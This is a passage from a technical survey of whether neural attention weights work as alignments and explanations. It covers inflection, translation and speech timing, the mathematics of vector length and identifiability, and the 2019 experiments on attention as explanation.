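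The counts probably include the networks' training words, because the soft network got only about 15 per cent of the counted CMUDict words and about 6 per cent of the counted NETtalk words wrong, compared with 30.5 and 26.8 per cent of the test words. Attention may be less orderly on unfamiliar words.

The number of words with crossings also depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold can only remove links, so the count can only fall or stay the same. At a threshold of zero, every soft-attention map would contain a crossing if both strings had at least two characters, because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Wu and colleagues report the count only at 0.1.

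At that level, a crossing need not mean that the network went back. Here is an invented example for two consecutive characters of *fliege*:

| Output | f | l | o | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| i | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.03 |

The largest weight moves forward, from the *l* to the *o*. But at a threshold of 0.1, the output *l* also links to the *o* and the output *i* links to the *l*, so these two links cross. At 0.15 the crossing disappears. Some of the 320 crossings may therefore come from blurred attention, and the gap between soft and hard attention may partly be a difference in sharpness. Still, the threshold makes the overall result more convincing, because nearly every word passed this strict test.

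However, an alignment can pass this test and still be wrong. The soft-attention links for *fliege* have no crossings, so they would pass, as would the linguist's. An alignment shifted by one letter throughout would also pass. Wu and Cotterell's forward-only model can't produce crossings, so its alignments would pass whether or not they were correct.

Wu and colleagues also judged the hard alignments "more interpretable". Their evidence is a pair of maps for one Finnish inflection, which both networks got right. They observe that the hard map has a clear boundary when the network predicts the prefixes. They didn't compare either map with a reference alignment or ask readers to use them.

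The hard model's sharper map is to be expected from how it learns. Its probability for the correct character is a weighted average over the states, which is largest when all the weight is on the best state, so training favours concentrated weights. Training favours concentration less in the soft model, because a blend of states can do better than any single state, as in the earlier example. A sharp map is easier to read, but its sharpness is not evidence that its links are correct.

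### Letters that have no partner

An aligner can leave an output letter unlinked when no input letter corresponds to it. Attention weights must add up to 1 at every step, so the model still assigns weight to some part of the input for that letter.

In inflection, attention can go to the grammatical tags if the network reads them as part of its input. In the 2017 maps, the soft network's input has an extra column for the tags. Ruzsics, Sozinova and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability for Morphological Inflection*, give the example of the Italian verb *scolorire* ("discolour"), whose third person plural is *scoloriscono*. They used a network by Peters and Martins with sparse attention over both letters and tags. By the largest-weight rule, the network copied *scolori* letter by letter, then took the *s* from the third-person tag, the *c* from the present-tense tag, the next *o* from the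 indicative tag, and the final *no* from the third-person tag again. The plural tag got no link. If every nonzero weight counts as a link, the *i* is also linked to the indicative tag.

The first seven links are obvious, but no grammar of Italian divides the ending this way. Italian verbs in *-ire* follow one of two patterns, only one of which has the extra *isc*, and Ruzsics and colleagues point out that the heatmap doesn't show why the network produced that pattern. They argue that single heatmaps give very little insight into what a network has learned about inflection, and that the analysis should work with groups of letters over many words. Their method merges neighbouring letters that have the same source into one unit, so that all verbs with the same change produce the same pattern. They also added attention over chunks of the lemma to find which chunk goes with which ending. In Finnish,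 Italian and Tagalog, the patterns they extracted were close to the inflection classes in grammar books.

In translation, much of the attention weight goes to spaces and punctuation. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2020), in *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation*, trained a recurrent network with a single attention head to translate Finnish into English one character at a time, with a separator symbol between words. Over a test set, the total weight on each Finnish character roughly followed how common the character was, but on average one separator received far more weight than one letter. A separator had the largest weight at 31.4 per cent of decoding steps, and at 29.6 per cent of the steps that produced an ordinary English character.

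Context mixing explains this better than alignment, which would mean that nearly a third of the English letters come from Finnish spaces. The encoder can collect information about a word in the state at the separator after it, and Tang and colleagues found that including the separators' states helped a classifier predict grammatical features such as case and number.

They then trained a new network whose attention could reach only the separators. Its translations scored 16.0 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.2 for the unrestricted network. A network that reads word pieces instead of characters lost more, falling from 16.9 to 14.3 when its attention could reach only the last piece of each word. The separators can therefore carry most of the information the decoder needs when the network is trained with this restriction. This doesn't prove that they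 carried as much in the original network, whose attention was not restricted.

Another explanation is that attention to a separator is a way of attending to nothing, as earlier work on the language model BERT had suggested for the separators between sentences. Tang and colleagues reject this for their network, on the grounds that a decoder with only one attention head must put it to use. This argument seems hasty, because a decoder that has written *transla* may need very little from the Finnish sentence to write *t*, and it can then place its attention weight anywhere without harming the prediction.

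Ferrando and Costa-jussà found good evidence for this kind of skipping in a transformer that translates German into English. They compared its attention with handmade alignments for 508 sentence pairs. In the layer that matched these best, 60.6 per cent of the alignment errors came from words whose largest weight fell on the final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence marker. In each of five training runs, the network learned to shrink the value vector of one of these tokens almost to zero. Attending to that token therefore adds almost nothing to the decoder's state, so the decoder has to rely on the tokens it has already produced.

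The words involved fit this account. The network put more than half of its attention weight on the final tokens for 49.1 per cent of prepositions and similar words, against 12.4 per cent of verbs and 6.8 per cent of numerals. In one example, it needed little from the German to write *gentlemen* after *ladies and*. These links are wrong as alignments, but they correctly show where the network made little use of the source sentence.

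### Attention shifted by a word

Attention can also fall a fixed distance from the expected word. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention of six recurrent translation systems with the links from fast_align, a standard alignment program. For each output word, they checked whether the input word with the largest weight was the one fast_align had chosen. They also added up the weight on fast_align's links.

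| Direction | Largest weight matches | Weight on fast_align's links |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In Koehn and Knowles's German-to-English example, every link appeared to be off by one position. The system still translated well, and they had no intuitive explanation for the shift. They called this system an outlier, but had seen equally large mismatches with other training data.

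Context mixing makes such a shift possible, because the state next to a word also contains information about that word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà describe another possible cause. At each step, a decoder takes in the word it has just produced and predicts the next one, so its attention might fit either word. In their transformer, attention in the early layers fitted the word just produced better, while attention in the late layers fitted the next word better. The alignment error rate, which is zero for perfect agreement with the human links, was 29.8 per cent for the word just produced and 47.7 per cent for the next word. Pairing the weights with the wrong word shifts the map by one position. This may not explain the shift in Koehn and Knowles's system, which was a recurrent network, and they didn't test whether it did.

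Attention needs some correction before it is useful to people who only want the alignments, for example to carry formatting over into a translation. Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on the final tokens to zero and gave more influence to the heads that contributed most to the output. This lowered the alignment error rate for the word just written to 22.1 per cent, compared with 21.0 per cent for GIZA++, an alignment program built on the statistical models of the 1990s, and 28.4 per cent for fast_align.

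### Timing words in speech

The most practical use of attention as an aligner has been in speech recognition. The input is a series of short slices of sound, and the alignment shows when each word was spoken. Subtitling and dubbing require these times, but recognisers don't normally learn to produce them.

Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, looked inside Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, for information about when each word was spoken. The medium-sized version has 384 attention heads linking its decoder to the audio. Whisper normally writes in word pieces, which are often whole words. Yeh and colleagues had it transcribe a recording, split the transcript into single characters, fed these back through the decoder, and recorded the attention at each one. The attention maps became sharper, although Whisper had not been trained to write character by character.

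They still had to choose among the heads. They gave each map $A$ a score that is high when its weights are concentrated:

$$s(A) = \sum_i \lVert A_{i,\cdot} \rVert_2 + \sum_j \lVert A_{\cdot,j} \rVert_2$$

The first sum adds the Euclidean lengths of the rows, and the second adds those of the columns. A row with all its weight in one of four cells has length 1, and a row with 0.25 in each has length 0.5. They averaged the ten highest-scoring maps for each recording. They then used dynamic time warping to find the path with the most weight that moves only forward through both text and sound.

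The table gives their results on TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which people marked the individual sounds by hand. A predicted word end counts as correct if it is within 50 milliseconds of the true one. The F1 score combines the share of predicted word ends that are correct with the share of true word ends that the method finds.

| Attention heads | Written in | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set in Whisper's official release | word pieces | 41.2 |
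| Average of the upper half of the layers | word pieces | 64.0 |
| Best single head for each recording | word pieces | 76.0 |
| Average of all 384 | characters | 42.4 |
| Ten highest-scoring for each recording | characters | 80.7 |
| Best single head for each recording | characters | 90.4 |

The Montreal Forced Aligner, a dedicated alignment program, scored 91.0. Whisper therefore contains maps that are nearly as good, but Yeh and colleagues had to look at the correct alignments to pick the best single head. With 384 maps to choose from for every recording, some of that agreement may be luck, but not all of it can be, because the ten-head average was made without the correct alignments and still reached 80.7.

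Sharpness alone was a poor way to choose a single head. The map with the highest sharpness score was never the best one on TIMIT, and using it alone gave an F1 of only 35.2. This is a reason to be cautious about judging the Finnish maps by their clear boundaries. The time-warping step also prevents crossed links in these alignments, however disorderly the attention is.

Yeh and colleagues found no small set of heads that worked for every recording. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, found almost the opposite in Qwen3-ASR, an open speech recogniser. Kim fitted a weighted mixture of all 448 of its heads to put as much attention as possible on the time span of each word. One head received 0.91 of the mixture, and only three others received more than 0.001. Kim then used the mixture to locate the gaps between words, as part of a system that restores the *uh*s and *um*s the recogniser leaves out. The two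 results don't contradict each other, because they come from different recognisers and different ways of choosing heads. But together they mean that nobody can assume in advance where a model's alignment heads are, or whether it has any fixed ones.

Other developers train the attention to match the times. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) describes a recogniser trained so that the average of ten attention heads, chosen for their agreement with TIMIT's alignments, covers the span of each word. *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech* (2026) attributes the better timing of CrisperWhisper, a modified Whisper, partly to training its attention on the Montreal aligner's output. This is sensible engineering, but it has the same problem as in 2017, because the maps then agree with an aligner that they learned from. The extra training isn't always necessary. On TIMIT,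 Yeh and colleagues got an F1 of 83.3 from ordinary Whisper's attention, which wasn't trained on timing, against 74.0 for CrisperWhisper on the same transcripts.

### How much a match is worth

In character-level tasks, even a very simple rule can agree with much of a reference alignment. Pairing letters purely by their position in the word gets three of the four links between *legte* and *lege* right. A high match score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of this diagonal pairing. The informative letters are those where the reference alignment departs from the diagonal, such as the last *e* of *lege* or the *e* after the *i* in *fliege*, and a typical word has few of them.

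If attention gets those letters right without having learned from an aligner, it has found the corresponding places in the input, which is enough for timing words. Matching a reference alignment is weaker as an explanation of the output, because the reference records which parts of two strings correspond, and the decoder may need other information to choose its next character. Ferrando and Costa-jussà make this point about translation, where references don't account for the words that a model predicts from what it has already written. Similarly, in inflection, the final *e* of *fliege* marks the subjunctive, so the network has to get it from the grammatical tags, and no letter of *flog* is the right one to attend to.

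A mismatch is just as hard to interpret. Koehn and Knowles's German-to-English system agreed with the aligner on only one word in seven and still translated well. Soft attention linked the first *e* of *fliege* to the *g*. Judging whether that was wrong requires knowing what the state at the *g* contained and how the decoder used it, and a linguist's alignment shows neither.

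## What an attention weight can say, by calculation

An attention weight multiplies an encoder state, so its effect on the output depends on the state's size and contents and on what the decoder does with the product. We can calculate from the formulas alone how far a weight and its effect can differ.

### The size of the vectors

Suppose one position has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 5. The first adds a vector of length 0.08 to the sum and the second adds one of length 1, so the second position contributes 12.5 times as much with a quarter of the weight.

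Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this argument about transformers, which transform each vector before averaging. They wrote the output of an attention head as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $W^V$, $b^V$ and $W^O$ are learned parameters. They proposed measuring a position's contribution by the length of the whole product, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of by $\alpha_{ij}$.

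In BERT, the lengths of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22 per cent around their average, so for most words the weight is a fair guide to the contribution. But in one head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. The weight is most misleading for the marker that separates two passages of text. BERT gives this marker very large weights, but the larger the weight, the shorter the vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words). The large weights and short vectors nearly cancel out, as in the translation model where the value vector of a final token shrank almost to zero. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but a word's weight hardly depends on how common it is.

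Vector lengths also gave better alignments than attention weights. In a German-to-English transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues linked each word to the source word with the longest weighted vector instead of the one with the largest weight. In the best layer, this lowered the alignment error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 per cent for the word just produced, and from 47.7 to 41.4 per cent for the next word.

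A similar calculation works for the recurrent network of Luong and colleagues. Its output layer multiplies the context vector and the decoder state by one matrix, $W_c$. If $A$ is the part of $W_c$ that applies to the context vector and $B$ is the part that applies to the decoder state, then

$$W_c[c_i; s_i] = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, A h_j + B s_i$$

Position $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} A h_j$. An LSTM keeps every number in a state between −1 and 1, so a state vector of 200 numbers has a norm of at most about 14. The norm can be much smaller, and $A$ can shrink the vector further. The last term, $B s_i$, comes from the decoder state and has no attention weight, so the attention map doesn't show how large it is.

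Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. If the vectors (5, 0) and (−5, 0) each have a weight of 0.5, each contributes a vector of length 2.5, but the two contributions cancel out. Gradients are another common measure of influence, but Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the gradient of a weighted sum with respect to one of its vectors is just that vector's weight, so it ignores the vector's size.

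### How much of each letter is in the average

Even a correct measure of each state's contribution would not show how much each letter contributes, because of context mixing. A simplified encoder shows how large the difference can be. Leave out the tanh, let $u_j$ be the input from the letter at position $j$, and let the left-to-right network keep a fixed fraction $v$ of its running vector at each letter:

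$$\overrightarrow{h}_j = u_j + v\,\overrightarrow{h}_{j-1} = u_j + v\,u_{j-1} + v^2 u_{j-2} + \dots$$

The right-to-left network does the same from the other end. Using the earlier attention weights for *flog*, the table shows how much of each letter reaches the context vector through both networks combined, as a share of the total.

| Letter | Attention weight | Letter's share, v = 0.5 | Letter's share, v = 0.9 |
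|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.04 | 10% | 19% |
| l | 0.10 | 20% | 22% |
| o | 0.76 | 51% | 38% |
| g | 0.10 | 19% | 22% |

When $v$ is 0.9, letters other than *o* contribute more than 60 per cent of the context vector, although the position of the *o* has about three quarters of the weight. In a real LSTM, the gates recalculate the fraction at every letter, so the shares differ from word to word and cannot be worked out from the attention map.

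With hard attention too, attending to a single encoder state does not mean attending to a single input token, as Shankar, Garg and Sarawagi (2018) note in *Surprisingly Easy Hard-Attention for Sequence to Sequence Learning*. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, point out that in transformers a line between two words on an attention map connects two mixtures of words. They also criticise adding up a position's attention over several layers, since the position may hold a different mixture in each layer.

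### Different weights with the same average

A further objection, from Brunner and colleagues, is that several sets of weights may produce exactly the same output. Naim and Asher (2024) explain why this matters in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*. Explaining an output by its attention weights implies that different weights would have produced a different output, which is false if other weights give the same result.

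Suppose that weights $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ give the same average of the states $h_j$. Subtracting one average from the other gives

$$\sum_j (\alpha_j - \beta_j)\,h_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j (\alpha_j - \beta_j) = 0$$

The second equation holds because both sets of weights add up to 1. If the two sets differ, the equations imply that the states are affinely dependent, which means that at least one of them is a combination of the others with coefficients that add up to 1 and may be negative. Three points on a line are affinely dependent, and so are any four points in a plane.

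The worked example for *flog* had four states of two numbers each, so they must be dependent. The state at the *g*, (1, 0), is half the state at the *f* plus a quarter each of the states at the *l* and the *o*. The decoder could therefore move the whole 0.10 from the *g* to the other letters, with 0.05 going to the *f* and 0.025 each to the *l* and the *o*, and get the same context vector. It could also raise the weight on the *g* to 0.18 without changing the vector. A reader of the map would draw different conclusions about the *g* in each case, although the output would be identical.

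With $n$ states of $d$ numbers each, dependence is certain only when $n$ is greater than $d + 1$. Each head in BERT works with 64 numbers, so dependence is certain for inputs of more than 65 tokens. Brunner and colleagues mention document translation, with inputs of 1,000 tokens. A ten-letter word with states of 200 numbers is far below the limit, so its states are normally independent. When they are, only one set of weights gives any particular average.

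The problem can also arise in an approximate form if two states are nearly identical, as might happen with the three *f*s of German *Schifffahrt* ("shipping"). If two of their states are 0.05 apart, moving 0.3 of the weight from one to the other moves the average by 0.015. The attention map would look quite different, but the output would probably be the same.

For long inputs, Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that cancels out in the sum. They call the remainder effective attention and accept that some of it may be negative. Naim and Asher consider negative weights too hard to interpret, so they propose a variant, efficient attention, whose weights always add up to 1. They also offer a proof that these weights can't be negative, but it is mistaken, because their method gives the *f* in the *flog* example a weight of about −0.01. Efficient attention is the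 same for every set of weights with the same output, but its values can't always be read as shares.

There is also a question of which alternative weights should count. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) requires that the attention head could have produced them itself. For some recurrent networks, this is enough to make the weights unique at any input length. When a network scores states with a dot product or a learned matrix, as the soft-attention network of Wu and colleagues does, every score has the form $q \cdot h_j$, where $q$ depends only on the decoder state. Suppose that $q$ gives the weights $\alpha_j$, that another vector $q'$ gives the weights $\beta_j$, and that both give the same average. Then

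$$\sum_j (\alpha_j - \beta_j)(\log \alpha_j - \log \beta_j) = (q - q') \cdot \sum_j (\alpha_j - \beta_j)\,h_j = 0$$

No term on the left can be negative, since the larger weight also has the larger logarithm. Each term must therefore be zero, so the two sets of weights are the same. This argument doesn't apply to transformers, which compute scores from keys but average the value vectors, or to cases where a researcher overrides the weights.

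For short words, then, uniqueness is the least serious of these objections. Vector size and context mixing apply to words of any length.

### The same weights in soft and hard attention

Even when the attention weights are unique, the position with the largest weight doesn't necessarily support the output. The following example uses invented numbers and again leaves out the tanh. A decoder has written *fli* and must choose between *e* and *a*. It gives the *o* of *flog* a weight of 0.6 and the *g* a weight of 0.4. The state at the *o* gives *e* a score of −2, the state at the *g* gives it a score of 4, and both give *a* a score of 0.

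Soft attention averages first and then computes a probability:

$$0.6 \times (-2) + 0.4 \times 4 = 0.4, \qquad p(e) = \frac{\exp(0.4)}{\exp(0.4) + 1} \approx 0.60$$

Hard attention, in the version that sums over positions, first computes a probability from each state. The *o* alone gives *e* a probability of 0.12, and the *g* alone gives it 0.98. The weighted sum is

$$p(e) = 0.6 \times 0.12 + 0.4 \times 0.98 \approx 0.07 + 0.39 = 0.46$$

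So with the same weights and scores, the soft network writes *e* and the hard network writes *a*. In both cases an attention map would link the new letter to the *o*. A linguist would also link *e* to the *o*, but nearly all the support for *e* comes from the *g*. In the hard network, the *g* supplies 0.39 of the 0.46, or 85 per cent (calculated before rounding).

The soft network has no such percentage. The *o* has the larger weight but lowers the score of *e* by 1.2, while the *g* raises it by 1.6. As shares of the final score of 0.4, these changes would be −300 and 400 per cent.

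In *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018) proved a limit on how far the soft and hard probabilities can differ. The limit depends on how sharply the probability curves as the weights change. If the probability changes linearly, the soft and hard probabilities are equal.

They also found signs that trained networks mostly avoid blends like the one above. When they trained a translation network with soft attention and tested it with the hard formula, using only the few positions with the largest weights, its predictions got only slightly worse. If the same is true of inflection, a soft network usually behaves much like a hard one, and its weights are more informative than the invented example suggests. Training with hard attention and testing with soft attention worked badly.

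### Before and after the letter is known

The 85 per cent in the example is an application of Bayes' rule. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the probability that output character $i$ aligns with position $j$ before the character is known. Once the character $y_i$ is known, the probability becomes

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\; p(y_i \mid a_i = j)}{\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\; p(y_i \mid a_i = k)}$$

Here $a_i = j$ means that character $i$ aligns with position $j$, and every probability also depends on the input and the characters written so far. The quantity $r_{ij}$ is position $j$'s share of the probability that the network gave to character $i$, which statisticians call the position's responsibility for that character.

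| Position | Weight | Responsibility for *e* | Responsibility for *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | 0.6 | 15% | 99% |
| g | 0.4 | 85% | 1% |

The weight is an average of the responsibilities over all the characters that the decoder might write, each counted according to its probability. For the *g*, that is 0.46 × 0.85 + 0.54 × 0.01, or about 0.40. A weight therefore describes a position's part in the whole prediction. The responsibilities are the relevant values for explaining why the network wrote *e*, because each describes a position's part in the probability of one character. They require almost no extra computation, since the hard model already computes every term in the formula. However, Wu and colleagues used the weights for their printed maps and their counts of crossed links.

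For translation from German to English, Deng and colleagues trained a second network, which reads both sentences, to estimate the responsibilities. In their example, these estimates linked the words *actually* and *violent* to the German better than the attention weights did. The translation network has to compute those weights before it knows the English word.

In *Posterior Attention Models for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Shankar and Sarawagi (2019) passed the responsibilities to the next decoding step. They report better output and more accurate alignments than with existing kinds of attention on five translation and two inflection tasks.

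It's not clear how often weights and responsibilities disagree in practice, but an experiment by Shankar and colleagues suggests that large disagreements are uncommon in translation. They trained networks to sum over the six positions with the largest weights, then restricted them to the top one when translating. The BLEU score fell from 24.7 to 24.5 for English to German and from 29.0 to 28.4 for German to English. If the top position had often given the right word a low probability, as the *o* does for *e* in the example, the scores should have fallen much further.

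In Wu and Cotterell's forward-only model, the responsibilities also depend on later characters. If the next output character must have come from the *o*, the current one can't have come from the *g*, because attention never moves back. The calculation therefore needs a second pass through the word, from end to beginning.

### What hard attention guarantees

In the 2018 model of Wu and colleagues, the prediction from position $j$ uses only the encoder state $h_j$ and the characters written so far. Changing the state at any other position would therefore leave this prediction unchanged, but it could change the prediction's weight, because the softmax divides by a total over all positions.

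This is an advantage over soft attention. The responsibilities add up to 1 and give a complete account of how the encoder states produced a character's probability at that step. Earlier states can influence that probability only through the characters the decoder has already written. Input feeding would remove this guarantee, because it passes earlier attention results to the decoder.

However, the account is about encoder states, and each state may contain information about the whole input. To produce the Finnish form *lipukkeelle*, this model takes as input the grammatical tags for part of speech, case and number, followed by the letters of *lipuke*. The encoder can carry information from the tags into every letter's state. So even if the network produced part of the ending with all its attention weight on the last *e*, the case tag might still have determined that part.

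The 2017 pointer model gives a weaker guarantee because its decoder's memory also holds the states it read earlier. When the pointer reaches the *o* of *flog*, the decoder has already read the states at the *f* and the *l*, so the information for the next letter could come from any of the three.

Under the formula, the decoder cannot directly use the states to the right of the pointer. While it writes *ie*, it has not yet read the state at the *g*, but it can get information about that letter through context mixing. Aharoni and Goldberg consider this a strength, because it lets the network handle changes that depend on distant letters even though its pointer can't jump.

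The pointer network therefore wrote *ie* while reading the state at the *o*, but not necessarily because of the letter *o*. Replacing the *g* with another letter would change the state at the *o*, and could change the output, even though the pointer had not reached the *g*. The position of attention is not a faithful explanation at the level of single characters in either model.

### Why additive explanations don't fit transformers

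Many explanation methods don't use attention weights. They give each part of the input a number and treat the output as the sum of these numbers, so removing a part should lower the output by that part's number.

Even the small soft-attention example doesn't behave like this. The score of *e* was 0.4. If attention can no longer reach the *g*, all the weight goes to the *o* and the score falls by 2.4, to −2. If attention can no longer reach the *o*, the score rises by 3.6, to 4. Measured by removal, the *g* therefore contributes 2.4 and the *o* contributes −3.6. These add up to −1.2 instead of 0.4, because removing one letter always increases the weight on the rest.

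Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, used this property of the softmax to prove that no choice of parameters can make a text-classifying transformer without position information additive, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output. Suppose an additive model adds 1.5 to a film review's score for each *perfect*, so that three add 4.5. In the transformer, every copy of the word has the same value vector. Since the attention weights add up to 1, the weighted average of these identical vectors is that same vector, and the output is the same for reviews made up of one, two or three copies of *perfect* and nothing else. This remains true with more layers, since each layer passes identical vectors to the next.

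Real transformers do add position information, which could in principle let them count the copies. But Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to undo the softmax for all possible inputs. They tested this by training BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with their usual position information, on artificial texts drawn from a ten-word vocabulary and labelled by an additive rule. As the texts repeated *perfect* more times, the transformers' output stayed almost constant, even with more layers. Simple networks without attention learned the rule fairly well.

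As a replacement, they propose an explanation with two numbers per word: a value $v$, which is the word's score when it stands alone, and an importance $s$, which determines its weight among other words:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

Here $t_i$ is the word at position $i$ and $F$ is the score of the text. The calculation is the same as in the soft-attention example, which had values of −2 and 4 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In one film review, *the* had a positive value but a very low importance, so it counted in the film's favour on its own but hardly mattered next to other words. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from a text, this method predicted the new output with up to 70 per cent less error than the best competing method.

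Additive scores can still be useful for ranking words. In a test that deletes words in order of their estimated importance, SHAP, a popular additive method, did as well on average as the best scores from the new method. The proof is about predicting the size of each word's effect, which is a stricter requirement than ranking the words correctly.

The result also needs care when applied to spelling, because the proof covers classifiers without position information, while a character-level transformer receives positions and writes a string. The argument about identical vectors doesn't apply to a recurrent encoder either, since it reads letters one after another and can give repeated letters different states. But in all these networks, the softmax makes the influence of one position depend on the other positions, so a single number for the influence of the *g* in *flog* need not hold once another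 letter in the word changes.

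## Experiments on whether attention weights explain predictions

Calculation shows that an attention weight can differ from a state's real influence, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in trained networks. The best-known experiments come from three 2019 papers, which reached conflicting conclusions. They mostly used classifiers, which read a text word by word and output one label, such as "positive" for a film review. Such a network needs no decoder, because it averages its encoder states using the attention weights and chooses a label from the result.

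### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) assumed that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested whether attention weights met these conditions on film reviews, news, medical records and other texts, mostly using a bidirectional LSTM encoder like the one in Aharoni and Goldberg's networks.

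For the first premise, they scored every word in two ways. A gradient score estimates how much the prediction would change if the word's input changed slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. For a leave-one-out score, they deleted the word, ran the network again and measured the change in its prediction. They then compared each ranking of the words with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ:

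$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose attention ranks the letters of *flog* in the order *o*, *l*, *g*, *f*, and leave-one-out scores rank them *g*, *o*, *l*, *f*. The rankings agree on the order of four of the six pairs of letters and disagree on two, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

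The table gives some of their averages. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for the two labels in the data.

| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
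| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

With an LSTM, attention and gradients agree only weakly. A τ of 0.37 means that they put about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement was higher in every task with the simple encoder, which processes each word on its own. This suggests that much of the mismatch arises because the LSTM's state for each word also contains information about other words.

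A long review contains many words that hardly matter, and their more or less random ranking lowers τ. Jain and Wallace admit this but point out that the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores. That agreement was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out scores.

To test the second premise, they kept a trained network's encoder states and replaced its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. In one negative review, the median change in the predicted probability across shuffles was 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In the same review, the original weights emphasised *waste* and the new ones emphasised *was*, yet the probability that the review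 was positive stayed at 0.01. They found such alternatives for many texts in every data set. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, which contain a few words that clearly indicate the disease. Moving the weight away from those words changed the prediction.

### Removing the states with the most weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They asked only whether an attention weight reflects how much the state it multiplies influences the output, regardless of which words that state contains information about. In classifiers with five or ten possible labels, they set one attention weight to zero, scaled up the others so they summed to 1 again, and checked how the output changed.

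Removing the state with the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random state did. In the exceptions, the two weights were usually close. But removing the state with the largest weight often had only a small effect. In one type of network, whose last layer of attention was applied to whole sentences (typically ten or fewer per text), removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the label in only about 9 to 14 per cent of texts. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often support the same label, so removing any one of them doesn't change it.

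They then removed states in order of attention weight until the label changed, and compared this with other orders. One of these ranked states by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order changed the label after fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because this gradient estimates the effect of changing a weight, and the test changes weights. Still, the result shows that the attention order often misses a smaller set of states that would change the label.

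The choice of encoder also made a large difference. When a recurrent encoder had read the whole text, the predicted label often stayed the same until most of the states had been removed. It changed much sooner when the encoder combined only neighbouring words, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking words by attention weight generally worked at least as well as ranking them by gradient.

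### Must an explanation be unique?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations that Jain and Wallace reported but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately and inserted them by hand. A trained network, however, computes its weights with parameters learned together with its encoder, and nobody had shown that one set of parameters could produce the alternative weights for every text.

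Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, since a second explanation doesn't make the first false. In a task with two labels, alternatives are almost bound to exist, because the network reduces an average review of 179 words to one number, and many combinations of 179 weights give the same number. The same applies to a short word such as *flog*, because even if only one set of weights gives a particular average of its states, many different averages could make *i* the most probable next character.

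They proposed four tests. In the simplest, they trained the network with equal weights on all words to see whether it needed attention. Its F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data set but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news topic data set. They concluded that in such cases "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they dropped the two news data sets from the other tests.

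They also trained the same network eight times from different random starting points, to see how much attention weights vary when no one is trying to change them. The weights varied surprisingly little for sentences from film reviews but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those patients. But this variation is also a reason for caution about reading a single network's weights as an explanation.

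Another test checks whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that sees each word without its context and must average them using weights supplied from elsewhere. The table gives this network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
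| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

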